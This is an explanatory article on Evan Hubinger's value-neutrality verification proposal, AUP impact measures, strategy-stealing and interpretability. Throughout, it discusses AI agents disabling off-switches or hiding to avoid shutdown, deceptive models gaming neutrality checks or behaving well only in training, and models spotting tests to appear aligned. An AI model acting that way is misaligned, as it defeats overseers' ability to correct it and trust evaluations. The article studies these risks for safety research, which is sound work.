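# Value-neutrality verification, Evan Hubinger's proposed use for AI impact measures

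## Impact measures, inner alignment and the strategy-stealing assumption

Value-neutrality verification is a proposed way to check whether an AI system's method of pursuing goals serves all goals about equally well. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it as a starting point for others to work on in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 15 October 2019. He was replying to *Reframing Impact* (2019), a series of posts on impact measures by Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University. Impact measures are formulas for how much an AI's action changes the world, or changes what can be achieved in it. Designers usually subtract the result from the AI's reward, but Hubinger thought the formulas would be better used to verify value-neutrality.

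### Why measure impact

Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The designers write the reward function, and anything they leave out of it does not affect the reward. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise that. Adding the missing penalty would not help much. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli point out in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) that an action can have any number of effects, and designers cannot list all the bad ones in advance. They would rather have designers state what the agent should do and leave a general-purpose penalty to cover the rest.

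The same reasoning applies to much larger accidents. In the stock example of an AI that turns the earth into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible, the loss of the earth is a side effect. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on an earlier impact measure, made this point in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. She said that human values are complicated and hard to specify, but that a general heuristic like low impact might be easier to capture.

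It is still not obvious what an impact measure should count. The crudest measure is the distance between the world's current and starting states, but it treats a box moved across the floor much like a box permanently stuck in a corner. Krakovna's measure, relative reachability, penalises an agent for losing the ability to reach states it could otherwise have reached. Turner's measure is based on goals rather than states.

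### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct the mistakes they see. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place does little harm, but one that breaks expensive equipment also makes the next round worse, whatever the corrected reward is. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and spilling paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. The designers' real goal is quite likely to be among those affected. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often keep its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it correctly.

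Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, turns this idea into a penalty on actions:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Here s is the current state and a is the action under consideration. The designers choose a finite list of extra goals, called the auxiliary set, each with its own reward function. The Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward that the agent could expect under goal i if it took action a now and pursued goal i as well as possible from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step. The symbol ∅ stands for the no-op, the action of doing nothing. Each term thus compares how well placed the agent would be to pursue one goal after acting with how well placed it would be after standing still. The agent then maximises an adjusted reward:

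R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the task reward, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The formula divides by Scale(s) because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. Doubling every number in the function leaves the best behaviour unchanged but doubles its contribution to the penalty. In the experiments, Scale(s) was the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing. Hubinger's restatement of the formula divides by a constant C instead.

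In a made-up case, an agent has three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing for the moment. Knocking over a vase lowers the first to 4, leaves the second unchanged and raises the third to 11, because the path is now clear. The penalty is 6 + 0 + 1 = 7, which is divided by a scale of 30. With λ at 0.67, the agent's reward falls by 0.67 × 7/30, or about 0.16.

The improvement in the third goal counts against the agent because the penalty uses absolute values, which discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers will switch the agent off unless it prevents them. If it hides from them, it keeps its ability to pursue all its auxiliary goals, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero. But hiding is a very large gain compared with being off, so the absolute value penalizes it heavily.

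The choice of baseline also matters. An agent that compares the world with its starting state incurs a penalty when the hands of a clock move. If the baseline is instead the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal may save it, collect the reward and then throw the vase away to match the baseline. AUP compares acting now with not acting now at every step.

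Even this comparison can miss effects that take time. If an agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, it loses hardly anything by doing nothing on the first, since it can still disable the switch on the second. In Turner and colleagues' example, the penalty for disabling the switch at once is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor they used. They address this by giving the agent a model of the world and having it compare the two courses of action several steps ahead.

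### The 2019 gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, small board-like environments in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Each offered one characteristic mistake:

- In Options, the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner on its way to the goal.
- In Damage, it could bump into a human.
- In Correction, it could disable an off-switch.
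- In Offset, it could rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.
- In Interference, it could stop a pallet that was moving towards a human.

The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the task. If it made the mistake, the experimenters deducted 2 from its score without showing it the deduction.

Each trial used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary reward functions, each of which assigned every state a number between 0 and 1. The agent learned the Q-values over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. The full version of AUP then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. The experimenters compared it with versions that lacked some feature, with relative reachability, and with an ordinary Q-learning agent that had no penalty.

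| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without planning ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
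| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Ordinary Q-learning | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The failures occurred where expected from the reasoning about shutdown and baselines, but the auxiliary goals had surprisingly little to do with the task. Five random goals were enough to protect the crate, whereas the experimenters should have needed an enormous number if the ability to achieve one goal had no bearing on the ability to achieve another. Turner and colleagues take this as support for the view that attainable utilities rise and fall together across a wide range of goals.

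The table is weaker evidence for AUP over relative reachability than it looks. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same step-by-step baseline and absolute value as AUP, which would mean that those two choices explain AUP's better results. AUP also penalized finishing the task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and with it any chance of pursuing the auxiliary goals. Finishing was therefore worth only 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished.

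These worlds were also tiny, with a few dozen states each. The follow-up by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used SafeLife, a game with billions of states built on Conway's Game of Life, and a single auxiliary goal that the agent derived from its own random exploration. Across four tasks, AUP caused between 28% and about 75% as many side effects as an ordinary agent, and it earned clearly less reward on only one. Overman and Bayati (2026) object in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method requires Q-values for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to set λ and gives no guarantee about how often the agent does harm.

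### Outer and inner alignment

The planning agents in the gridworlds maximised R_AUP because their programmers built them to. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers the case in which a trained neural network itself searches through possible plans for those that score well by some internal objective. The programmers don't write this objective. Training selects it because it led to good scores on the training examples, and it may differ from the objective the programmers specified.

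That leaves two gaps to close. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what people want, and inner alignment means that the trained model's goal matches the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner gap with an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that has learned to reach doors behaves the same as one that has learned to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently head for the red objects. This would be a failure of inner alignment, because the training objective correctly rewarded reaching doors. If the designers had wanted the agent to leave the building but rewarded it for reaching any door, the failure would have been one of outer alignment.

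An impact penalty is usually a term in the training objective, but Turner hoped impact measures would do more than repair objectives. In *Reframing Impact* he wrote that such a measure would be the first proposed safeguard that "maybe actually stops a powerful agent with an imperfect objective from ruining things", and that it would do so without assuming anything about the objective. He also considered alternatives, including corrigibility. A corrigible AI tries to do what its users want and lets them correct it, even if it does not fully know their values. Turner suspected that corrigibility had a simple core principle but could not yet say what it was, and he worried that an agent might move so fast that its early actions made it impossible to correct.

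### The strategy-stealing assumption

A corrigible AI leaves people time to work out what they want. An unaligned AI with a fixed goal does not need that time. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained why such an AI might still not pull ahead while people deliberate. He posted it on 16 September, a month before Hubinger's proposal.

Christiano borrows an argument from Jessica Taylor's work on games in which players divide a fixed total. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can acquire influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, and the humans together should expect 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

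The symmetry needs defending, and Christiano makes it an explicit assumption that for anything an unaligned AI might do to shape the distant future, a group of humans of about the same size could do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence. The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where a player in certain symmetric games can adopt any winning strategy the opponent might have. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. For example, an aligned AI can copy an unaligned AI's way of making money exactly and pay the proceeds into a different bank account. Most other ways of gathering resources seem similarly easy to copy. Christiano allows that some strategies are hard to copy, such as manoeuvres under obscure parliamentary rules that happen to favour one set of values. A minority also can't always copy a majority, because working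 mainly with people who share one's values is more effective when there are more of them.

Christiano did not think the strategy-stealing assumption was strictly true, and he had no clean argument for it. He thought it was close enough to the truth to use as a default while worrying about the ways it could fail. He thought this partly because human decisions now hardly change which futures are physically possible. Most of those possibilities depend on distant stars, and reaching them some decades later matters little over millions of millennia. Extinction aside, people can affect how much weight different preferences carry, and today that depends largely on how many resources the people who hold them control. The assumption also gives alignment researchers an easier target. They need only build an AI that lets humans compete for flexible influence on equal terms and work out what they want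 later, rather than one that already knows what humanity would want on reflection.

Much depends here on an assumption that is only approximately true. The 99-group argument works only if every group is about as competent as the AI, and Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. The first, which he considered the most important, is that people may learn to build smart AI without learning to align it. If every sufficiently smart AI ends up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, then building one is an excellent strategy for people who want paperclips, but people with other goals can't steal it. Hubinger's neutrality score is meant to measure a less extreme form of this asymmetry, in which an AI works for any goal but works better for some than for others.

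## Hubinger's argument for separating an AI's goal from its way of pursuing goals

Hubinger was answering Turner's claim that an impact measure might stop a powerful agent with an imperfect objective from ruining things. The objective could be imperfect because the training objective was badly written or because the trained model had learned the wrong goal. Hubinger doubted that impact measures were the right remedy for either problem.

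### Three uses he doubted

Designers normally add an impact measure to the loss, the number that training minimises. This does little for inner alignment. A trained model may pursue a goal that happened to score well in training rather than try to minimise the loss, and a new term in the loss needn't become part of that goal. The maze agent that has learned to seek red things could be trained with a penalty for broken vases, and avoid vases during training, without becoming generally reluctant to break things.

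Hubinger had described the wider problem a month earlier in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (September 2019). Good average behaviour in training guarantees, at most, good average behaviour in similar situations. A model that understands its training might also behave well only to keep training from changing its real goal.

He made one exception in a footnote. Changing the loss also changes which models training finds easily, and the easiest one to find might now be aligned. He was sceptical of relying on this because it would be hard to know whether it had worked. Matthew Barnett, who had catalogued the possible uses of impact measures, imagined a more direct route. Designers would build each model around an explicit optimiser with a readable goal, and add the penalty to that goal while testing the model. Barnett found it hard to picture exactly how this would work.

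An impact penalty in the loss could still help with outer alignment. But Hubinger thought a measure would have to capture basically everything people might care about to solve outer alignment, and he could not see what the measure would then add. He preferred amplification, in which a person who can consult the model oversees its training. If low impact turned out to matter, the person and the model should be able to work that out together.

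This is his most disputable argument. Turner designed AUP so that nobody would have to list what people care about. The crate survived with only five random auxiliary goals, which suggests that a measure can protect something without describing it, though it doesn't show that such goals would cover everything that matters in the real world. Hubinger's standard was also high. A penalty that only reduced the damage from a bad objective would not solve outer alignment, but it might still be worth having.

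The third use avoids the trouble with the loss. Designers could train a model to convince an overseer that the algorithm it runs internally meets some standard of low impact. This would be mechanistic verification, checking a property by examining a model's internal workings and not only its behaviour. Hubinger agreed that this could help with inner alignment and that Turner might have had it in mind all along. But he thought a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility was more promising to work towards, although he admitted that his own attempt at one was incomplete.

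Turner had already given a reason to prefer impact measures to corrigibility. He wrote in *Reframing Impact* that a proposed safeguard shouldn't include a step where someone solves an opaque, hard problem. With an impact measure, "we have the math, and then we have the code", whereas corrigibility had no formula. But that advantage shrinks once someone has to verify the measure inside a neural network, because doing so is also an opaque, hard problem.

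### What Turner wanted from impact research

Turner shared much of this pessimism. He later wrote that he was not that excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He thought competition would tempt developers to drop a safeguard that added to their costs. If people could build powerful AI but not align it, the first group to set its system's limits too loosely could ruin things for everyone. Limiting each agent separately might also do nothing about a slow decline to which many agents contributed. He also conceded that there was no good account of how impact measurement would help much with inner alignment.

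He kept working on it for what he and others call deconfusion, which means reaching the point where people can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. He credited the AUP work with a formal account of why so many different goals give an agent reason to seek power, and with a clearer idea of what "impact" means. On AXRP in 2021, he also described two more direct aims for research on side effects. The practical one was to get a robot to do its job without breaking things. The more ambitious one concerned artificial general intelligence, for which people may never be able to write down an objective that captures every nuance of what they want.

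The two researchers therefore agreed more than they appear to in their 2019 exchange. Both expected the study of impact to be useful mainly for something other than a penalty on powerful agents, but only Hubinger had a particular application in mind.

### Dividing the model

The application came from a training scheme that Christiano had suggested and Hubinger developed in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The scheme aims to rule out unacceptable behaviour, which is narrower than poor performance. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting both count as acceptable. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and the designers penalise the model for that behaviour. But some of the inputs that matter are future situations, which nobody can construct in detail beforehand.

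Christiano therefore made the adversary's job easier by requiring it only to describe a kind of situation. In Hubinger's version, an overseer then estimates how likely that kind of situation is to arise and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. The penalty depends on the product of these two probabilities. If a situation has a 2% chance of arising and the model has a 10% chance of misbehaving in it, the product is 0.2%.

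An overseer can't run the model on a situation it can only describe, so it has to look inside the model to judge what the model would do. It remains uncertain by default and doesn't pass a model it can't understand. Hubinger thought the most critical condition was that there be a model that is competent, not too hard for training to find, and transparent enough to satisfy such an overseer.

Hubinger suggested dividing the model into parts to make the overseer's work easier. The suggestion rests on a conjecture that the most competitive models will be those that optimize in a highly coherent way. If so, it should be possible to separate such a model into a world model (its picture of how the world works), an optimization procedure (which works out how to achieve a goal), and the goal itself. Designers would give each part its own place in the model's architecture. They would reward the model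 during training for being easy to inspect, then inspect the trained model to confirm, for example, that the whole world model was in the part designed for it.

The overseer would then have to verify directly that the goal was aligned, but would only have to check that the world model and the optimization procedure were value-neutral. Hubinger suggested AUP and relative reachability as possible tools for checking neutrality, since both measure how much an action favors one set of values over others. He later developed this suggestion into the October proposal.

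In October he described only two pieces, the goal and the optimization procedure, and suggested that the overseer might check the goal for corrigibility. He no longer included the world model, although it could also favour some goals over others. An AI that knew a lot about finance and very little about friendship would serve someone who wanted money better than someone who wanted company, even if its planning favoured neither goal.

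Hubinger argued for checking the procedure even when the goal is sound, because a model with an aligned goal can still search for plans in a way that is not aligned. For instance, it might train a second model to pursue its goal, and that model might learn a simple proxy instead. He also worried about a procedure that worked only for goals that are very easy to specify. An AI with such a procedure could try to do what its users want and still give them much more of some things they value than of others.

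### Strategies that are hard to justify

Hubinger claimed that verifying value-neutrality could also help safe AI systems stay competitive. The strategy-stealing assumption requires people's AI systems to match whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence. To keep these systems safe, Christiano relied on informed oversight, in which an overseer who understands what the AI knows evaluates its actions. Hubinger pointed out that, to stay competitive, an AI may need strategies that are very difficult to justify to such an overseer. He proposed that the AI could use a strategy without the normal evaluation if it could definitively show that the strategy was value-neutral.

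Suppose an AI that manages a charity's investments finds a trading strategy through a search too long for anyone to follow. The overseer might still be able to establish that the same search would have worked equally well for any other goal the charity could have had. That would be some evidence that the AI had not steered the result towards a goal of its own.

Neutrality would rule out little besides favouritism. A fraudulent strategy might serve every goal on the list equally well, even though an overseer who understood it would reject it. The check on the goal would have to exclude such a strategy by establishing that the AI is trying to do what its users want and that they don't want fraud, so the shortcut is only as safe as that check.

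### Objections to the split

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted this separation, guessing that many ways to achieve intelligent thought don't factor easily into a world model, a search and an objective. He didn't object to studying systems of that form for insight, but he worried about proposing the division as an actual plan. He decided to leave this opinion out of a newsletter he was preparing because he could not say clearly what bothered him. In a later discussion of the October proposal he was firmer, and said his main crux was that he did not expect anyone to be able to separate optimization from objectives cleanly.

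Hubinger had made the split conditional on his conjecture about coherent optimizers, and he offered an alternative in case it was false. Designers could train a purely predictive model, which would have a world model but no goal, and a person could use its predictions to decide what to do. He was unsure whether people working this way could keep up with other approaches. The alternative also has no optimization procedure to test for neutrality, so if Shah was right about how intelligent systems work, an overseer would have nothing to apply the October proposal's check to.

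One commenter also expected the two pieces to be hard to separate, because a system that cares only about certain things may plan in ways that are good for those things but incomplete for others, so its supposedly neutral piece would not be neutral. Hubinger agreed that some optimization procedures work better for some values, but he didn't think the problem was that bad. He used "optimization procedure" to mean a concrete way of making decisions, such as predicting which action will produce the most value according to a world model and then taking it. Designers should avoid, as far as they can, procedures that systematically favour some values.

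The objection still applies to whatever procedure training produces, even though a rule as general as "predict the best action and take it" looks neutral. A model that has only pursued one goal has had no pressure to stay good at pursuing others, and it may well have picked up shortcuts that suit that goal alone. Hubinger's reply describes the kind of procedure he wanted but gives no reason to expect training to produce it. One could read the objection as an argument for a neutrality check, since the check would expose such shortcuts, but it also suggests that many models would fail.

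Another commenter objected that a model that was only pretending to be aligned might try to pass the neutrality check by appearing neutral whenever someone was measuring it. A pass would then give little assurance about what it did the rest of the time. Hubinger replied that the check examines the algorithm the model implements internally rather than its output. He accepted that a model could still game the check unless it was myopic, and said this was why a guarantee of myopia was important.

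A myopic model optimizes only for its performance on the immediate task. Deceiving an overseer to gain freedom later means giving something up now for a future benefit that a myopic model's objective doesn't include. Guaranteeing myopia would therefore remove the incentive for deception, which seems a better basis for trust than trying to catch every attempt. But myopia is a property of the model's objective, and good behaviour can't establish it for the same reason that it can't establish neutrality. Hubinger's answer thus adds another internal property for the overseer to verify.

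### Mechanistic verification in 2026

All of this depends on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The need for it has grown because some models now recognise when they are being tested. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe one case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at spotting tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with recognising tests from the model's internal activity, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time.

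A newer tool goes further by describing a model's internal activity in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, including Hubinger, present it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The tool works on activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes between reading words and producing them. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a description must contain much of the activation's information if the activation can be rebuilt from it.

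Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports using the tool to look for unstated suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs that it suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on problems from a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary use. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly to confirm these numbers, but they moved as one would expect, and rewriting the tests to be more realistic lowered them.

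Another experiment comes closer to the check that Hubinger wanted on a model's goal. The researchers took a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate into every recipe. An automated auditor with the new tool but no access to the training data identified the motivation between 12% and 15% of the time. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability methods. This is a large improvement, but an auditor that misses a planted goal in at least 85% of attempts is far from able to certify that a goal is good. The descriptions also contain many false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for recurring themes and look for confirmation elsewhere.

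Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed direction. For years it mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so relying on what they write is riskier. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support the monitors that Anthropic runs on its models in use, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda and colleagues explained.

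Partial knowledge is often enough for monitoring, since one suspicious description can be reason to investigate. Hubinger's split requires much more, because an overseer would have to establish that no part of the model's goal lay outside the piece labelled as its goal. It is hard to see how anyone could do that without a nearly full account of the network, and both teams have stopped treating a full account as their main objective.

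## The neutrality formula and what it measures

Suppose an overseer had a full account of a network and could point to its optimization procedure. The overseer would still need to know what makes a procedure neutral. Hubinger's informal answer was to start with some distribution of resources or utility over a set of goals and then give every goal the use of the same procedure. If the procedure is neutral, the distribution stays as it was. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* he turned this idea into a score:

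neutrality(f, Y) = stdev({ V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op) : y ∈ Y })

Y is the set of goals, and y is any one of them. The optimization procedure f takes a goal and returns a policy f(y), which is a rule for choosing an action in every state. V_y(f(y)) is the expected utility of following that policy, judged by goal y and with later utility discounted. V_y(no-op) is the same measure for doing nothing. The difference between the two is goal y's gain from the procedure. The neutrality score is the standard deviation, stdev, of these gains, which measures how far they spread around their average. Despite the name, a higher score means that the procedure is less neutral.

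For example, a robot on a board might earn a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. One goal's destination is two steps away and another's is five. A planner that looks only three steps ahead reaches the near destination, for a value of 0.9² = 0.81, but not the far one, so the gains are 0.81 and 0 and the score is about 0.4. A planner that looks ten steps ahead reaches both, so the gains are 0.81 and 0.59 and the score falls to 0.11. No planner could remove the remaining 0.11, because the far destination is five steps away for every planner. Hubinger's December 2020 revision, *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing*, replaces the value gained with optimization power so that hard and easy goals can be compared fairly.

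### Three changes to AUP

Hubinger adapted the score from the AUP penalty and listed three differences between them. One is that AUP scores an action, whereas the neutrality score covers a whole policy. He did not think this was a real distinction. AUP was meant for training, where an agent needs a penalty at every step, but he wanted a property of the algorithm. He agreed in a footnote that a whole-policy score would make a poor training penalty.

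The change matters more than he acknowledged. AUP evaluates a single action against every goal, but the neutrality score gives each goal its own policy, so with four goals it compares the results of up to four different courses of action. Doing nothing also lasts for one step in AUP but continues throughout in the neutrality score.

Hubinger saw the standard deviation as a real difference from AUP, whose penalty amounts to an average of the changes across goals. He described impact and neutrality as "moments of the same distribution", with impact the first moment (the mean) and neutrality the second (the spread). This description is loose, because AUP's numbers all come from one action, while the neutrality score's come from a different policy for each goal. It fits better with the version in Shah's summary of the proposal, which takes the standard deviation of the changes that a single action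 causes. Shah considered the switch from actions to policies minor.

The remaining difference is that the neutrality score has no absolute value. AUP treats a gain of 10 and a loss of 10 alike, as did Hubinger's first version of the score. Turner suggested in the comments that a version without the absolute value would also be interesting. Hubinger concluded that the absolute value had been a mistake, since a neutral procedure should help or hurt all goals equally, rather than help some and hurt others. He removed it from the formula and credited Turner.

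These made-up figures for four goals show what the changes do:

| Gains of the four goals | Average size, ignoring sign | Neutrality score | Is any goal worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 | no |
| 20, 0, 20, 0 | 10 | 10 | no |
| 10, −10, 10, −10 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| −10, −10, −10, −10 | 10 | 0 | yes |

The standard deviation can distinguish four gains of 10 from gains of 20, 0, 20 and 0, but an average of the kind AUP uses cannot. The row with alternating gains and losses shows why the formula drops the absolute value. Taking absolute values would turn all four numbers into 10 and make the score 0, so a procedure that advanced half the goals at the expense of the other half would count as perfectly neutral.

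A procedure that does nothing also scores 0, as does one that harms every goal equally, so an overseer would have to check the average gain as well as the score. When the list of goals is long, the score can also stay low even if one goal does badly. If 99 goals gain 10 each and the hundredth loses 10, the score is only about 2. That is much lower than the score for gains of 20, 0, 20 and 0, where no goal loses anything.

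### Turner's non-obstruction

In November 2020, Turner proposed calling an AI non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if people are at least as able to achieve each of those goals with the AI on as with it off. The AI has one fixed policy, while people adapt their plans to whichever goal they have. In his example, people can end up with either donuts or dogs if they leave the AI off, but the AI always brings about pancakes if they turn it on. It therefore obstructs anyone who prefers donuts or dogs to pancakes. An AI that doesn't know what people want can avoid this by leaving them enough control to steer the future themselves.

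Non-obstruction allows gains to be very uneven. Turner described an AI that is especially good at helping people paint things blue, which can still be non-obstructive for every goal it doesn't set back. A procedure with the same pattern of gains would get a high score on Hubinger's measure, meaning it is far from neutral. A procedure that sets every goal back by 10 would count as perfectly neutral, even though it leaves everyone worse off. Neither standard implies the other, so a cautious overseer might want both.

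Uneven gains matter most when people compete. Turner's definition of non-obstruction concerns a game between one person and one AI, so it doesn't cover a rival who gets much more out of the same AI and uses the advantage to buy up everything else. Hubinger needed a measure of evenness because the strategy-stealing assumption is about this kind of competition. Non-obstruction has had more attention since. Carey and Everitt (2023) analysed it formally in *Human Control*, alongside other ways for people to stay in control of an AI.

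### Units and shares

The score also depends on the units of utility, which are as arbitrary as those of reward. In a simple example not taken from Hubinger's post, four gains of 10 have a score of 0. If someone doubles every number in one goal's utility function, the gains become 20, 10, 10 and 10 and the score rises to 4.3, although the AI behaves exactly as before. Adding a constant to a utility function does not change the score, because the constant cancels out when one subtracts the value of doing nothing. In a footnote, Hubinger asked readers to suppose that units were comparable across goals, but he did not explain how to make them so.

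AUP has a milder form of this problem. Its scale term corrects only the overall size of the penalty, so an auxiliary goal with inflated values still gets too much weight relative to the others. This is tolerable in AUP because it only makes the agent more careful about some things than about others. But the neutrality score consists entirely of comparisons between goals, so the choice of units determines how much a gain for one goal counts against a gain for another.

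The score can also contradict Hubinger's informal criterion that the distribution should not change. Suppose one goal starts with holdings of 90 and another with 10. If the procedure adds 10 to each, the gains are equal and the score is 0, but the larger holding's share of the total falls from 90% to 83% (100 out of 120). If the procedure instead doubles both holdings, the shares stay at 90% and 10%, but the gains are 90 and 10 and the score is 40.

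The conflict disappears when every goal starts with the same amount, as in Christiano's 99-group argument. For unequal holdings, comparing ratios would be closer to the informal criterion, for example by taking the standard deviation of the logarithm of V_y(f(y)) / V_y(no-op). This measure is 0 whenever the procedure multiplies all holdings by the same factor, and it doesn't depend on the choice of units. However, it makes sense only for quantities with a true zero, such as money or land, and utility usually has none.

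It is unclear which quantity Hubinger most wanted to keep stable. Wei Dai, who had discussed the post with him, reported that strategy-stealing was originally about maintaining a distribution of resources, and that Hubinger had moved somewhat towards maintaining a distribution of value. The two can differ greatly, since the same sum of money may advance one goal a lot and another hardly at all.

### The maze and the off-switch

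Turner illustrated his version without the absolute value by describing a maze with two one-way doors, each leading to half of the possible destinations. He said every policy that goes anywhere is highly non-neutral, because going through either door rules out the destinations behind the other. If there are four destinations worth 10 each, an agent that goes through the left door loses access to two of them. The changes in the value it can attain are 0, 0, −10 and −10, which have a standard deviation of 5.

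Turner's example concerns a fixed policy, but Hubinger's formula applies to a procedure that chooses a policy for each goal. A competent procedure goes left or right depending on where its goal is. If the destinations are equally far away, every goal gains the same amount, so the score is 0.

If someone has one robot and wants things from behind both doors, the robot must give up half of them, and that good score can't be used to predict how it will choose. The formula also doesn't cover conflicts between goals, because it evaluates each goal separately. A procedure might do equally well at preserving a forest and at selling its timber, but two copies of the AI can't do both in the same forest. Hubinger wanted to guarantee that an AI deployed in service of many different values would not systematically favour some of them. That guarantee would also require knowing what happens when the copies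 interfere with each other.

A second disagreement with Turner concerned objective impact, which is impact that matters to agents whatever their goals are. In *Reframing Impact*, Turner had argued that objective impact, opportunity cost and the everyday notion of power were aspects of the same phenomenon. Hubinger wanted to add value-neutrality to the list. He proposed that an action has objective impact to the extent that it is not neutral, meaning that it changes which values control which resources.

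Turner replied that avoiding deactivation is good for almost all goals, so its benefit should vary little across almost any set of goals. If four goals each gain 10 because the AI has escaped shutdown, the score is 0, even though AUP's absolute value was meant to penalise this behaviour. Hubinger answered that he had been thinking there of how resources are distributed among all the agents in the world, whereas most of the post considers a single AI serving different goals.

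*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) gives mathematical support for the idea that most goals favour staying switched on. It proves that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make it optimal, for most reward functions, to seek power by keeping a range of options available. These symmetries exist in many environments where an agent can be shut down. But the theorem is about how many goals benefit, and the neutrality score depends on how much each one benefits. An AI whose goal is to tidy a room in the next hour gains little from staying switched on tomorrow, while an AI whose goal is to map the galaxy gains a great deal. If those gains were 1 and 100, their standard deviation would be 49.5. Turner's counterexample therefore works only for goals that benefit by similar amounts, and whether the amounts are similar again depends on the choice of units.

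Turner later lost confidence in this line of work as a guide to real systems. In May 2023 he added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. His criticism is a good reason not to use such theorems to predict how trained models will behave, but it weakens the counterexample less, because the counterexample only requires that staying on would help with most goals.

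### What researchers can compute now

Hubinger edited his post to add some remaining work. The formula requires the value of an entire policy over all the situations the AI will meet in use, and nobody can sample those situations beforehand. It also requires a set Y that contains all the values people care about. He hoped someone would find a way around both requirements. He also wanted researchers to translate other impact measures into measures of neutrality, explore what such measures capture, and run reinforcement learning experiments.

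The score's biggest disadvantage compared with AUP is that it requires a complete Y. In the SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues did not assume that the auxiliary set contained the goal the designers actually intended, and one auxiliary goal was enough to reduce side effects. They also tried two, four and eight goals. The results for four and eight surprised them, because adding goals in the earlier gridworlds had reduced side effects without hurting task performance. They suspected that one goal was enough because attainable utilities rise and fall together, as they did in the gridworlds.

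The neutrality score can't benefit from this correlation in the same way. With one goal in Y, the standard deviation is 0 whatever the procedure does. With many goals, a low score means that the procedure serves those goals about equally well, but it could still serve a goal outside Y much worse. People are most likely to leave out the goals they don't know how to write down, and Hubinger was worried about procedures that neglect those goals.

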